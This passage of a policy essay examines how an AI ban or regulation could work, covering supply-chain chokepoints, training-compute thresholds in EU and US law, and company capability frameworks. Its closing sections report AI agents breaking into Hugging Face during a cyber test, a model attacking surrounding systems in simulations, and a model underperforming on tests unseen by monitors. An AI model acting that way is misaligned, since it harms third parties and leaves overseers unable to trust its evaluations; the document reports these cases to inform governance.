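The best stage to regulate is the one with the fewest actors, which need not be the earliest. Almost 450,000 gas wells operate in the United States, but the 500 largest operators produce more than 93 per cent of the gas. For coal, moving upstream hardly reduces the number of actors, and Metcalf and Weisbach prefer to tax it at the mines partly because the same tax could cover the methane that mines release. Politics also affects the choice of stage. When Metcalf and Weisbach wrote, every existing carbon-pricing scheme applied further downstream, to power stations and large factories. They suggest that European governments may have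 wanted to spare motorists, who already paid high fuel taxes.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 uses the same approach for a prohibition. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used in refrigerators and aerosol sprays, destroyed ozone in the upper atmosphere once they escaped. Nobody could have inspected every refrigerator, but only five American companies made CFCs when governments negotiated the treaty. The treaty limits each country's production and its consumption, which it defines as production plus imports minus exports. Officials can calculate consumption from factory and customs records alone.

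Most CFCs eventually leaked into the air, so limiting production prevented few harmless uses. The Montreal Protocol leaves out CFCs that manufacturers convert into other chemicals, and governments exempted a few essential uses, such as asthma inhalers.

However, counting lawful producers leaves out others who could produce illegally. Rich countries stopped making CFCs for most purposes by 1996, and smugglers then brought them in from countries that had more time to comply. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising since about 2012, after the worldwide phase-out. Researchers later traced much of the increase to eastern China, which they could do because the gas turns up in air samples far from its source. A secret training run would release no such gas, so it could not be detected this way.

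The chokepoint for nuclear weapons is in the middle of the supply chain. Many countries have uranium ore and about 30 run nuclear power stations, but a bomb requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and only about 15 countries have plants that enrich uranium. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope a uranium bomb needs, from about 0.7 per cent in natural uranium to at least 20 per cent in highly enriched uranium.

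The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, defines a "significant quantity" of each nuclear material as roughly the amount at which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. This is 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. About 28 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 per cent contains that much uranium-235, as does 125 kilograms enriched to 20 per cent.

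*The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome (a lawyer's take)* presents these quantities as a model for AI law. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a common name for AI that matches people across most tasks. The essay argues that a ban on "whatever could lead to human extinction" would take effect only when nobody was left to enforce it, so legislators need precise limits on precursors. It favours limits on tested abilities, such as self-replication, and treats caps on compute as a blunt substitute.

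The IAEA, however, uses a significant quantity to plan its inspections, not as a legal limit. Countries lawfully hold many times that much plutonium under inspection. The figure therefore resembles a compute threshold that triggers inspections more than it does a cap.

### The AI supply chain

Few companies make the equipment for advanced AI. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024), many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three manufacturers, while each of the dual-use goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, has between 6 and 59 worldwide.

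The next table covers that chain, from the machines that print circuits onto silicon to the people who download open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can copy. The hardware counts are approximate.

| Stage | Main actors | Number | How well a rule here separates forbidden from permitted use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines for the most advanced chips | ASML | 1 | Very badly: the machines also make chips for phones and laptops |
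| Chip fabrication | TSMC, Samsung and Intel, plus SMIC in China with older machines | 3 or 4 | Badly: a factory can recognise an AI chip but not its eventual use |
| Chip designers | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and others | About 10 | Badly: a designer knows its first customers but not what they will run |
| Large data centres | Cloud companies, AI developers and governments | Dozens or hundreds, depending on what counts as large | Fairly well: an operator can see how many chips a job uses, and for how long |
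| Frontier developers | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and several others | 5 to 12, or more at a low threshold | Best: a developer knows the aim of a training run and can test the model |
| Users of open-weight models | Anyone with a suitable computer | Unknown, probably millions | Well in principle, but nobody can watch them all |

The range for developers comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on the industry. Its mid-2025 list of very large models includes models from 12 developers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers the computing capacity of five top developers, and its *Leading AI companies* refers to six leading AI firms in China alone.

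In general, each step upstream reduces the number of actors a ban must regulate but makes the ban more over-inclusive. Suppose a dangerous training run needs 100,000 chips and the world has 5 million. A regulator who controls only the factories could rule out such a run only by keeping the world's stock below 100,000 chips, which would eliminate 98 per cent of everyone else's computing. A regulator who can inspect data centres could instead forbid any single training run from using more than 50,000 chips and leave other work alone, but would have to inspect every data centre and make sure nobody splits a run between several of them.

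Carbon taxes largely avoid this trade-off because a tonne of coal does the same damage in any furnace, whereas a chip can be used by a hospital one month and for a forbidden project the next.

The pattern also has exceptions within AI, such as high-bandwidth memory, a component that sits beside the processor in most AI chips. Three companies make most of it, and phones and laptops hardly use it, so a limit on this memory would affect fewer bystanders than a limit on lithography machines. It would also take effect quickly because, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the bottlenecks in AI chip production in 2025 were this memory and advanced packaging, which joins the components together, rather than the processors.

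Frontier developers are another exception. They are fewer than the large data centres and know much more about what they are building, so regulating them appears better on both counts. But the table includes only developers whose work is public. Inspectors would have to find secret ones by looking for unexplained chips and electricity use.

Governments can also combine stages, for example by letting chip designers sell only to approved buyers, which is roughly how American export controls have worked. Such a law applies to a few sellers, but its success depends on everyone who later handles the chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, though trade statistics cannot prove smuggling.

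Suppose each smuggled chip costs $40,000, including a share of the server, so that $3.2 billion buys 80,000 of them. If each performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, together they could do about 6.9 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, more than Epoch AI estimated for any model on its mid-2025 list. Smuggled chips probably go to many separate buyers, which makes a single run of that size unlikely, but a regulator can't count on that.

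Users of open-weight models are the hardest group to regulate, and most of them pose little risk. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that the average downloaded model grew from 827 million parameters in 2023 to 20 billion in 2025, while the median rose only from 326 million to 406 million. Most people therefore download tiny models, and the few who download enormous ones raise the average. At two bytes per parameter, a 406-million-parameter model takes up about 0.8 gigabytes and fits on a phone. Kimi K2, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, needs about 1,000 gigabytes even at one byte per parameter, so running it takes a powerful server. A law that applied to everyone who downloads models would mostly affect people with phone-sized ones. Stopping the developer from publishing a dangerous model would be far easier.

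### How the threshold and the date change the number

The number of frontier developers depends on where the law draws the line. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* put the number of models above 10²⁵ FLOP at over 30 in June 2025, and the detailed list has 33. Of these, 19 came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Compute estimates are available for 25 of the 33 models, and sorting them by size gives these totals:

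| Threshold (FLOP) | Models at or above it | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 25 | 12 |
| 2 × 10²⁵ | 16 | 8 |
| 5 × 10²⁵ | 6 | 5 |
| 10²⁶ | 2 | 2 |

Doubling the threshold from 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP removes a third of the developers, but Epoch AI's estimates of compute from test scores were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Eight models, all made by OpenAI or Google, have no estimate, and some of them may have exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP. Another 22 models probably fell below 10²⁵ FLOP but might not have. Outside estimates are therefore too rough to decide who is covered, and a regulator would need developers to report their own figures.

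Proposed international agreements differ far more than that. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares four that cap training compute. One would prohibit training above 10²⁴ FLOP, one above 10²⁵, and two above 10²⁷. All 33 models on the mid-2025 list would have exceeded the lowest limit, and none the highest. The proposal with the lowest limit would also license or monitor any cluster as powerful as 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, so it would regulate universities and small companies too.

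European law shows how many companies a low compute threshold can cover. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the European Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, images or video. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Commission's AI Office sent formal questions about training data and copyright to more than 30 companies in August 2026. The office wrote only to companies that had neither published the required summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks, so the law must cover more companies than that. The guidelines limit over-inclusion by excluding models trained only for a narrow task such as chess, even at 10²⁴ FLOP.

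A fixed threshold also covers more models each year. Developers announced about two models a month above 10²⁵ FLOP during 2024, and at that pace the total would have passed 60 by October 2026. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 such models by the end of 2028. For a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030, with low and high scenarios for 2030 of 61 and 528.

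The main reason is that the largest training runs keep growing. In the middle scenario they grow 4.6-fold a year, so a fixed threshold set at a fifth of the largest run is only about 1 per cent of the largest run two years later. By contrast, only 11 new models a year would use at least a tenth as much compute as the largest run by 2030. A legislature could therefore keep the regulated group small by defining its threshold as a share of the largest run. But a model does not become safer when someone trains a bigger one, so a relative threshold would release dangerous models from regulation as the largest run grew.

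The number of developers may grow more slowly than the number of models, since one company can train a dozen models. These forecasts don't include the number of developers, which matters most to a regulator who must visit companies and read their reports.

### Whom a ban on superintelligence would affect in practice

A ban on superintelligence legally applies to everyone, even a student with a laptop, but in practice it restricts only those who could come close to building one. Belfield thought in 2024 that international rules for frontier AI could focus on 5 to 10 of the world's biggest companies, and that by 2030 a leading training run might require hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. If superintelligence takes that much money, an outcome-based ban would cost less to enforce than its wording suggests. Inspectors would still have to work out where to look, and they would probably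 start with whoever owns the most chips.

This concentration might not last. Belfield lists several developments that would weaken the case for regulating through compute. More compute might stop producing better models, or efficiency gains might let developers do the same work with much less. Developers might also learn to spread a training run across many smaller sites, or have to do so because no single site could get enough electricity. Inspectors looking for a few enormous data centres could then miss the run.

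Open-weight models could end the concentration faster, because anyone who downloads a model can continue its training without paying for the work already done. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight model is 6 to 7 months behind the leading closed models in cyber capabilities. If the same delay held for general ability, a regulator who let the leading companies approach superintelligence would have about half a year before many others could start from the same point. The delay may be longer, because cyber skills are only one part of general ability and developers may stop publishing their best models. But the risk of such a short delay is a reason to restrict the publication of model weights well before any model reaches the forbidden level.

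A lasting ban would itself bring more actors close to the limit. Leading developers stay ahead partly by spending more every year. If the law stopped them at a fixed amount of compute, catching up would become cheaper as chips improved. A training run above 10²⁵ FLOP cost tens of millions of dollars in 2025. If a run costs $50 million and computing becomes a third cheaper each year, it would cost about $10 million after four years and $2 million after eight. The number of companies able to exceed the limit would eventually grow from perhaps a dozen to hundreds.

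An outcome-based ban has a similar problem if the leaders stop just short of superintelligence and everyone else keeps advancing. A limit on chip production would slow the others, but it would also restrict everyone who wants chips for harmless uses.

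## Training-compute thresholds in law and how they age

American and European lawmakers have used training compute to decide which AI models to regulate, usually setting the threshold at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers who cross a threshold must meet certain duties, mostly to test, document and report, but they may still train the model, or even one that uses a hundred times more compute.

| Measure | Threshold (FLOP) | What crossing it triggers |
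|---|---|---|
| US executive order of October 2023, revoked in January 2025 | 10²⁶ | Reports to the federal government on training, security and safety tests |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | A presumption of "systemic risk", with duties to evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | 10²⁶ | A public report on each new model and incident reports within 15 days; larger companies must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk |
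| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | 10²⁶ | Similar duties, with incident reports within 72 hours |
| US Senate bill S. 2938, introduced in September 2025 | 10²⁶ | Compulsory participation in a federal testing programme |

The European duties carry the heaviest penalties now in force. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

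The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), S. 2938, a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, comes closer to a prohibition. It would require developers to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Anyone who deployed a model without complying would pay at least $1 million a day. But the bill sets no pass mark, so a developer could release a model with alarming test results. It also defines "artificial superintelligence" without banning it. The programme would help Congress judge whether AI systems could reach that level, and would propose ways to prevent or manage it, possibly including nationalisation. The department would use compute to choose which models to test, then test them for the dangerous outcome.

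New York's frontier AI law briefly combined an input-based threshold with an outcome-based prohibition. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 used compute to identify large developers' frontier models and prohibited deploying any that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that amendments in March 2026 removed this prohibition and a requirement for independent audits. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* still forbids companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue from developing or operating a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the regulator's costs.

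### The case for compute

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler wrote the best-known defence of these thresholds, *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They argued that compute correlates with a model's capabilities and risks, that developers can measure it early, and that outsiders can verify it. They wanted regulators to use it as a first filter to find models that deserve a closer look, not to decide what safeguards a model needs.

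A developer can estimate compute early because it depends mainly on two design choices, the number of parameters and the amount of training data. For most language models, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, a word or piece of a word, that the model processes:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens takes about 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer would know before buying any computing time that the initial run would fall just short of 10²⁶. By contrast, nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists, or count its users until after release. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) stresses this difference in timing, because a law cannot easily demand precautions during training from a developer who learns only afterwards that the law applies.

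A large run is also difficult to hide. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days takes about 11,600 chips that each do 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, the site uses about 16 megawatts day and night. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that power meters can reveal such a load but cannot distinguish AI training from, say, climate modelling. Cloud companies' billing records contain more detail. Software has also identified AI training from power and network data with 95 per cent accuracy in cooperative conditions.

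Even with that accuracy, most flags can be wrong if training jobs are rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 large jobs are AI training and the software classifies 95 per cent of each kind correctly. It flags 95 training jobs and 495 others, so only about one flag in six is correct. Nobody has systematically tested the method against people who are trying to fool it.

Compute can be verified in principle, but in practice regulators rely on what developers tell them. Ansari found that neither the EU, the United States nor Britain had an independent technical means of checking reported compute. By one estimate he cites, chips that meter their own use would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. Bommasani and colleagues warn that if nobody else can check, companies may decide that a law does not apply to them, as happened with an earlier New York rule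 on AI.

### Hooker's objections

Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, criticized the thresholds in her 2024 paper *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She argued that lawmakers who set a threshold assume they can predict which abilities will appear at which scale, even though the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. She also objected that no model then in use had reached 10²⁶ FLOP, so the American threshold did not address any harm that existing models were doing.

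One of her examples compares Falcon 180B, a large open-weight model released in September 2023, with Llama 3 8B, which came out seven months later and outperformed it. Falcon had 180 billion parameters and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, which took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Llama had 8 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which took about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. Because Llama used only about a fifth of Falcon's compute, a threshold set between the two would have covered only the weaker model.

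In 2025, Bommasani and colleagues concluded that regulators should not use compute thresholds alone, and that such thresholds may work best as an easily applied first screen, which is close to what Heim and Koessler had proposed. Article 51 of the EU AI Act adds a second stage to this screen. It lets the Commission classify a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above that threshold (AI Act Service Desk).

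California's legislators dealt with another of Hooker's complaints, that developers can improve a model greatly after its main training run. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), adds up the compute used in the original run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Fine-tuning is further training on selected material, and reinforcement learning rewards a model for successful answers. The model in the example above, at 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would become a frontier model in California after about 4 × 10²⁴ more FLOP of fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. New York copied this definition.

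These replies work for laws that impose duties. If the screen catches a harmless model, its developer writes some unnecessary reports, and if it misses a dangerous one, the Commission has another way to bring it under the law. A ban based on compute, by contrast, would stop the harmless model altogether and leave the dangerous one legal unless the law also contained some other test.

### How a fixed number ages

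Falcon and Llama illustrate a general trend, in which developers need less and less compute to reach a given ability. Suppose that the amount falls by a factor *a* each year. An ability that first took *X* operations takes *X* ÷ *a*ᵗ after *t* years, and it fits under a cap of *C* as soon as

*X* ÷ *a*ᵗ ≤ *C*, which is the same as *X* ≤ *C* × *a*ᵗ

Suppose the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of *a* each year. After *t* years, a fixed cap of *C* permits models as capable as those that needed *C* × *a*ᵗ when the cap was set.

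Estimates of *a* vary widely. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), a study by Epoch AI researchers, covered models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, which puts *a* just under 3. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines scores from many tests, estimates about 6. Aaron Scher estimated 16 to 60 in a December 2025 post on models from 2023 to 2025, though he called it a quick analysis that might contain major mistakes.

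| Yearly factor *a* | What a cap of 10²⁶ permits after 1 year | After 3 years | Time until it permits what first took 10²⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 × 10²⁶ | 2.7 × 10²⁷ | 4.2 years |
| 6 | 6 × 10²⁶ | 2.2 × 10²⁸ | 2.6 years |
| 16 | 1.6 × 10²⁷ | 4.1 × 10²⁹ | 1.7 years |
| 60 | 6 × 10²⁷ | 2.2 × 10³¹ | 1.1 years |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The lowest concerns how well models predict text after their main training run, while Scher's includes the gains from later training. Scher also measured how little compute later developers need to match an ability already demonstrated. These developers can train on the output of larger models without counting those models' compute in their own totals, so some of the apparent efficiency may come from that uncounted compute.

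The highest figure also can't have held for long. If *a* had been 60 for three years, an ability that took 10²⁶ FLOP in 2023 would take only 4.6 × 10²⁰ in 2026. That is less than the usual estimates for training GPT-2, a 2019 model that could barely write a coherent one-page story. A rate of 60 might describe particular abilities over a short period, but it seems a poor basis for a law meant to last a decade.

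Even if the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by only a factor of three each year, a cap loses most of its force within a few years. The lowest cap in any of the proposed treaties is 10²⁴ FLOP. After three years, it would permit models as capable as those that first took 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, which is roughly what outsiders estimate for GPT-4, the leading model of early 2023.

This reasoning has an important gap when the forbidden thing is superintelligence, because all the estimates come from abilities that models already have. Nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take, or whether any amount would be enough with present methods. A cap might keep it out of reach for decades, or developers might find a method that gets there well below the cap, in which case the trend would have been no use to legislators.

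### The same number catches more ordinary models

A fixed threshold also ages in the opposite direction, covering more models as training runs grow. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens more models were likely to exceed the EU's threshold within months.

A compute threshold can become too broad and too narrow at the same time. Suppose that in 2026 one company trains an unremarkable customer-service model with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while another uses the best available methods to train a model with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The EU AI Act presumes systemic risk only for the first model. But if the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year (*a* = 3), the second model can do what would have taken about 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2023, more than ten times the Act's threshold.

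Raising the threshold would exempt the first company, but only lowering it would catch the second. Whether to raise or lower it depends on the law's purpose. California's legislators want to follow the frontier, so their threshold should rise as the largest training runs grow. They accept in the statute's opening findings that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks, and they leave those risks to future legislation. That is reasonable if the main worry is abilities nobody has seen before, since the largest models will probably show them first.

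A ban has to keep an ability out of everyone's reach, including the followers', so its threshold has to fall over time. With *a* at 3, a cap of 10²⁶ in 2023 would have had to drop to 3.7 × 10²⁴ by 2026 to hold ability at its 2023 level. In Europe, however, nearly all the political pressure has been to raise the threshold. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany wanted a higher one to ease the burden on their own companies, and a study that Ansari cites recommends 10²⁶.

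### What weakens the proxy

Training compute tracks a model's ability less closely than it did when legislators chose it as a measure. Bommasani and colleagues list the shift towards using more computation when models run, which training compute leaves out, as one of the main reasons not to rely on it alone. S. 2938 defines "computing power" to include what developers use to run models, but its threshold applies only to training.

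Distillation, which trains a smaller model on the output of a larger one, causes a different problem because it passes on much of the larger model's ability for a fraction of the compute. New York's original law treated a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model too. The amendments of March 2026 removed that clause and brought the definition into line with California's. That spares companies from applying two definitions, but a distilled model now escapes New York's law if its own training stays under 10²⁶ FLOP, a gap that a ban would need to close.

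Compute is also harder to attribute when several organisations share the work. One might train a base model that another improves, or each might contribute part of a training run. California's cumulative count covers modifications to "a preceding foundation model", which helps in the first case if the second company knows how much compute the first used. Ansari notes that regulators cannot independently determine whether developers have split training across reporting boundaries. Dividing a large chemical purchase into small ones creates a similar problem, but with compute, the cloud companies that might notice see only their own customers.

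A limit on compute may itself speed up the search for more efficient training methods. The best evidence comes from US export controls, which have restricted China's access to advanced chips since 2022. Nvidia responded by selling the H800, a version of its leading chip with slower links to other chips, until the government restricted that too. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s and described its methods in a December 2024 technical report. Its engineers wrote software that let the chips keep calculating while data moved between them, and did much of the arithmetic at lower precision. V3 activates 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its main training run took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold. V3 matched leading American models of the time on many tests.

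DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said earlier that year that the company's problem was access to chips, not money, which fits the idea that scarcity prompted the work. But one company is weak evidence, and DeepSeek might have written the same software anyway. American developers with plenty of chips also try to make training more efficient, because it lets them train a better model on the same budget. Some of the slower chip's effects were also specific to that chip.

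A legal cap on training runs could have a stronger effect than export controls. Companies would keep all their chips and money but could not train anything larger, so they could spend the surplus on experiments. But the benefits of some methods appear only in very large runs, and a cap would prevent researchers from trying them. It is hard to say which effect would be larger. If the first were, the cap would raise *a*, and the table above would be too optimistic.

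### Changing the number

Every threshold here comes with some way to revise it, since its drafters expected the technology to change.

| Measure | Who can change the number | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| US order of 2023 | The Secretary of Commerce | President Trump revoked the order before any final rule |
| EU AI Act | The Commission, by a delegated act | Still 10²⁵ in the official text of 27 July 2026 |
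| SB 53 | The legislature, with yearly advice from a state department | First advice due by 1 January 2027 |
| RAISE Act | The legislature, with yearly reports from the regulator | First report due in 2028 |
| S. 2938 | Congress, by approving a definition that the Secretary of Energy proposes | The bill is a proposal |

The EU has the quickest procedure, because a delegated act lets the Commission amend details of a law without new legislation. Article 51 requires the Commission to change the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art, including improvements in algorithms and hardware. In July 2025 the Commission was preparing to brief governments on an update, and it listed a review among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But by April 2026 it had not committed to a change, and the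 EU left the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold in place when it amended other parts of the Act that summer. The ability that 10²⁵ FLOP could produce grew about threefold in the year after July 2025, at the lowest estimate of *a*.

Part of the delay may be deliberate. Bertuzzi describes a tension between keeping up with the market and giving companies predictable law. A company planning a year-long project could fairly complain if the threshold moved halfway through. California's statute directs the department that advises on updates to favour definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. All three criteria favour keeping compute as the measure, wherever the threshold is set.

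American legislators have been less willing to delegate. In 2024 the California Assembly considered amendments to an earlier bill, SB 1047, that would have let a state body update the definition of a covered model from 2027. The governor vetoed the bill, and under SB 53 the Department of Technology can only recommend changes. For such changes, S. 2938 requires a joint resolution, which both chambers must pass and the president must normally sign. That is about as hard as passing a new statute.

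For a ban, Congress or a parliament could avoid repeated votes by writing the decline into the law. A cap that started at 10²⁶ FLOP and fell to a third of its previous level each year would keep pace with the lowest estimate of *a*. If the true figure were 6, the cap would still loosen twofold a year in terms of ability, or 32-fold over five years. By then it would have fallen to 4.1 × 10²³ FLOP, an eighth of what DeepSeek used for V3 and less than what was used in 2024 to train Llama 3 8B, which fits on a good laptop. A law meant to prevent a model that nobody has yet built would therefore also forbid companies to train models that millions of people already use.

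## AI companies' capability thresholds: measuring an outcome before it does harm

A capability test avoids the main weakness of a compute threshold because it still applies when a developer finds a way to train a dangerous model with less compute. Since 2023, several AI companies have regulated themselves with such tests, under written frameworks that name dangerous abilities and set out safeguards for models that have them. The companies adopted these frameworks voluntarily, so their record can't show how developers would behave under a law with inspectors and penalties, but it is the best available trial of capability thresholds on frontier AI.

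### If a model can, then the company must

In announcing the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2026) describes the original September 2023 version as a set of if-then commitments, under which the company would introduce stricter safeguards if a model exceeded a certain level of ability. OpenAI published a similar policy, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023.

The table gives three of the levels, as OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 define them. CB stands for chemical and biological weapons.

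| Level | A model reaches it if it can | Company's judgement in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a broad goal | GPT-6 Astra reaches it |
| Anthropic's CB-1 | Significantly help people with a basic technical background to obtain and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | Mythos 5.1 may reach it, so Anthropic treats it as if it does |
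| Anthropic's CB-2 | Replace the rare experts whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon of that kind | Mythos 5.1 does not reach it |

A company does not break its framework by building a model that crosses one of these levels. When an OpenAI model does so, the company must have stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. A 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy or store a model if its abilities were far enough below the next threshold, or if it had passed the threshold and the required safeguards were in place. The frameworks require a halt only when the safeguards are missing, so they resemble the European and American compute laws more than a ban.

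### What the tests can settle

The ability to carry out cyberattacks is fairly easy to measure safely, because testers can let a model attack a machine they own. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that those flaws had appeared in the model's training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts also had it attack a well-protected browser and operating system, and it broke out of the browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. This is very close to the definition of Critical, although someone still has to decide how many systems count as "many".

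Nobody can test a biological weapon in the same way, so Anthropic has to use substitute tests. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, and Anthropic considers any score above 0.80 notable. On virology questions that include images, it scored 0.58, compared with an expert average of 0.22. Anthropic says its models now pass most of the quick tests it can run, so it can't argue convincingly that the risk is low, but that passing them isn't strong evidence that the risk is high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

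The judgement on CB-2 therefore depends heavily on a few people. Experts tried to plan an attack with the model's help, then rated that help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (the insight of a world-leading expert). Two chemistry experts found Mythos 5.1 comparable to a knowledgeable specialist (a score of 3), while another gave it 0. The biologists' median score was 2. No expert has yet given any Anthropic model a 4.

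In another exercise, five biologists each worked with an expert in language models to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plans of plant-disease specialists from those of general microbiologists, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. This is some evidence that the model can already replace specialist knowledge, but there were only five teams, the specialists were not necessarily world leaders, and the specialists noticed technical problems that the model had missed. Anthropic concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model's poor strategic judgement, weak original ideas and mistakes that only an expert would catch keep it below CB-2. The company still restricted access to the model's help with some biological research.

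The company also writes the definition it applies. In May 2026 Anthropic revised its CB-2 threshold, which had focused on help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry on ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms. The new wording, about replacing world-leading specialists, sounds harder to meet. Anthropic called the change a clarification and maintained that its earlier arguments for placing models below CB-2 would hold under either wording. When it released Claude Mythos 5 the next month, Anthropic judged that the model fell short of CB-2 but found this "a much less clear judgment" than before. It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. An outsider could reasonably wonder whether Mythos 5 would have met the threshold under the old wording.

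### Astra crosses the line

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August 2026 that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI had concluded this the night before, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September it declared that Astra had reached the level. It began releasing Astra two days later, and its *Safety overview* (2026) described Astra as the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra's advanced cyber abilities, but OpenAI planned to extend access to more people who defend computer systems.

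The threshold led OpenAI to encrypt saved copies of the model, monitor all of the model's work with software, and require it to pass alignment tests before staff could use it. Monitoring outside customers alone took significant computing power. Still, 27 days after the first warning, the model was moving toward public release. The framework worked as OpenAI had designed it, changing the terms of Astra's release without preventing it.

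It is hard to tell how much of the delay the threshold caused. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cyber test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks and did not restart one large run until 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the incident and Astra's possible Critical level as reasons for more urgent work on safeguards. The incident also showed that a capability test can do the harm the rule was meant to prevent, because a regulator who wants to know whether a model can break into protected systems has to let it try.

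Once a model crosses the threshold, preventing harm depends on whether its safeguards are good enough, and OpenAI decided that as well. In tests that used tricks to obtain forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If each new trick had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, someone who tried ten would have a 59 per cent chance that at least one worked (1 − 0.915¹⁰). The real chance should be lower because other filters supplement the model's own refusals, but a high refusal rate alone doesn't show that the safeguards are good enough.

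OpenAI also simulated the conditions of the Hugging Face incident. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to attack surrounding systems in 56 per cent of runs, while Astra never did. A later revision of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings. Models may recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. The system card also reports that Astra, when instructed to underperform in tests, could do so without the monitors noticing. A model that did this without instruction could score below any capability threshold, even one that its real capabilities exceeded.

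### Who decides when to stop

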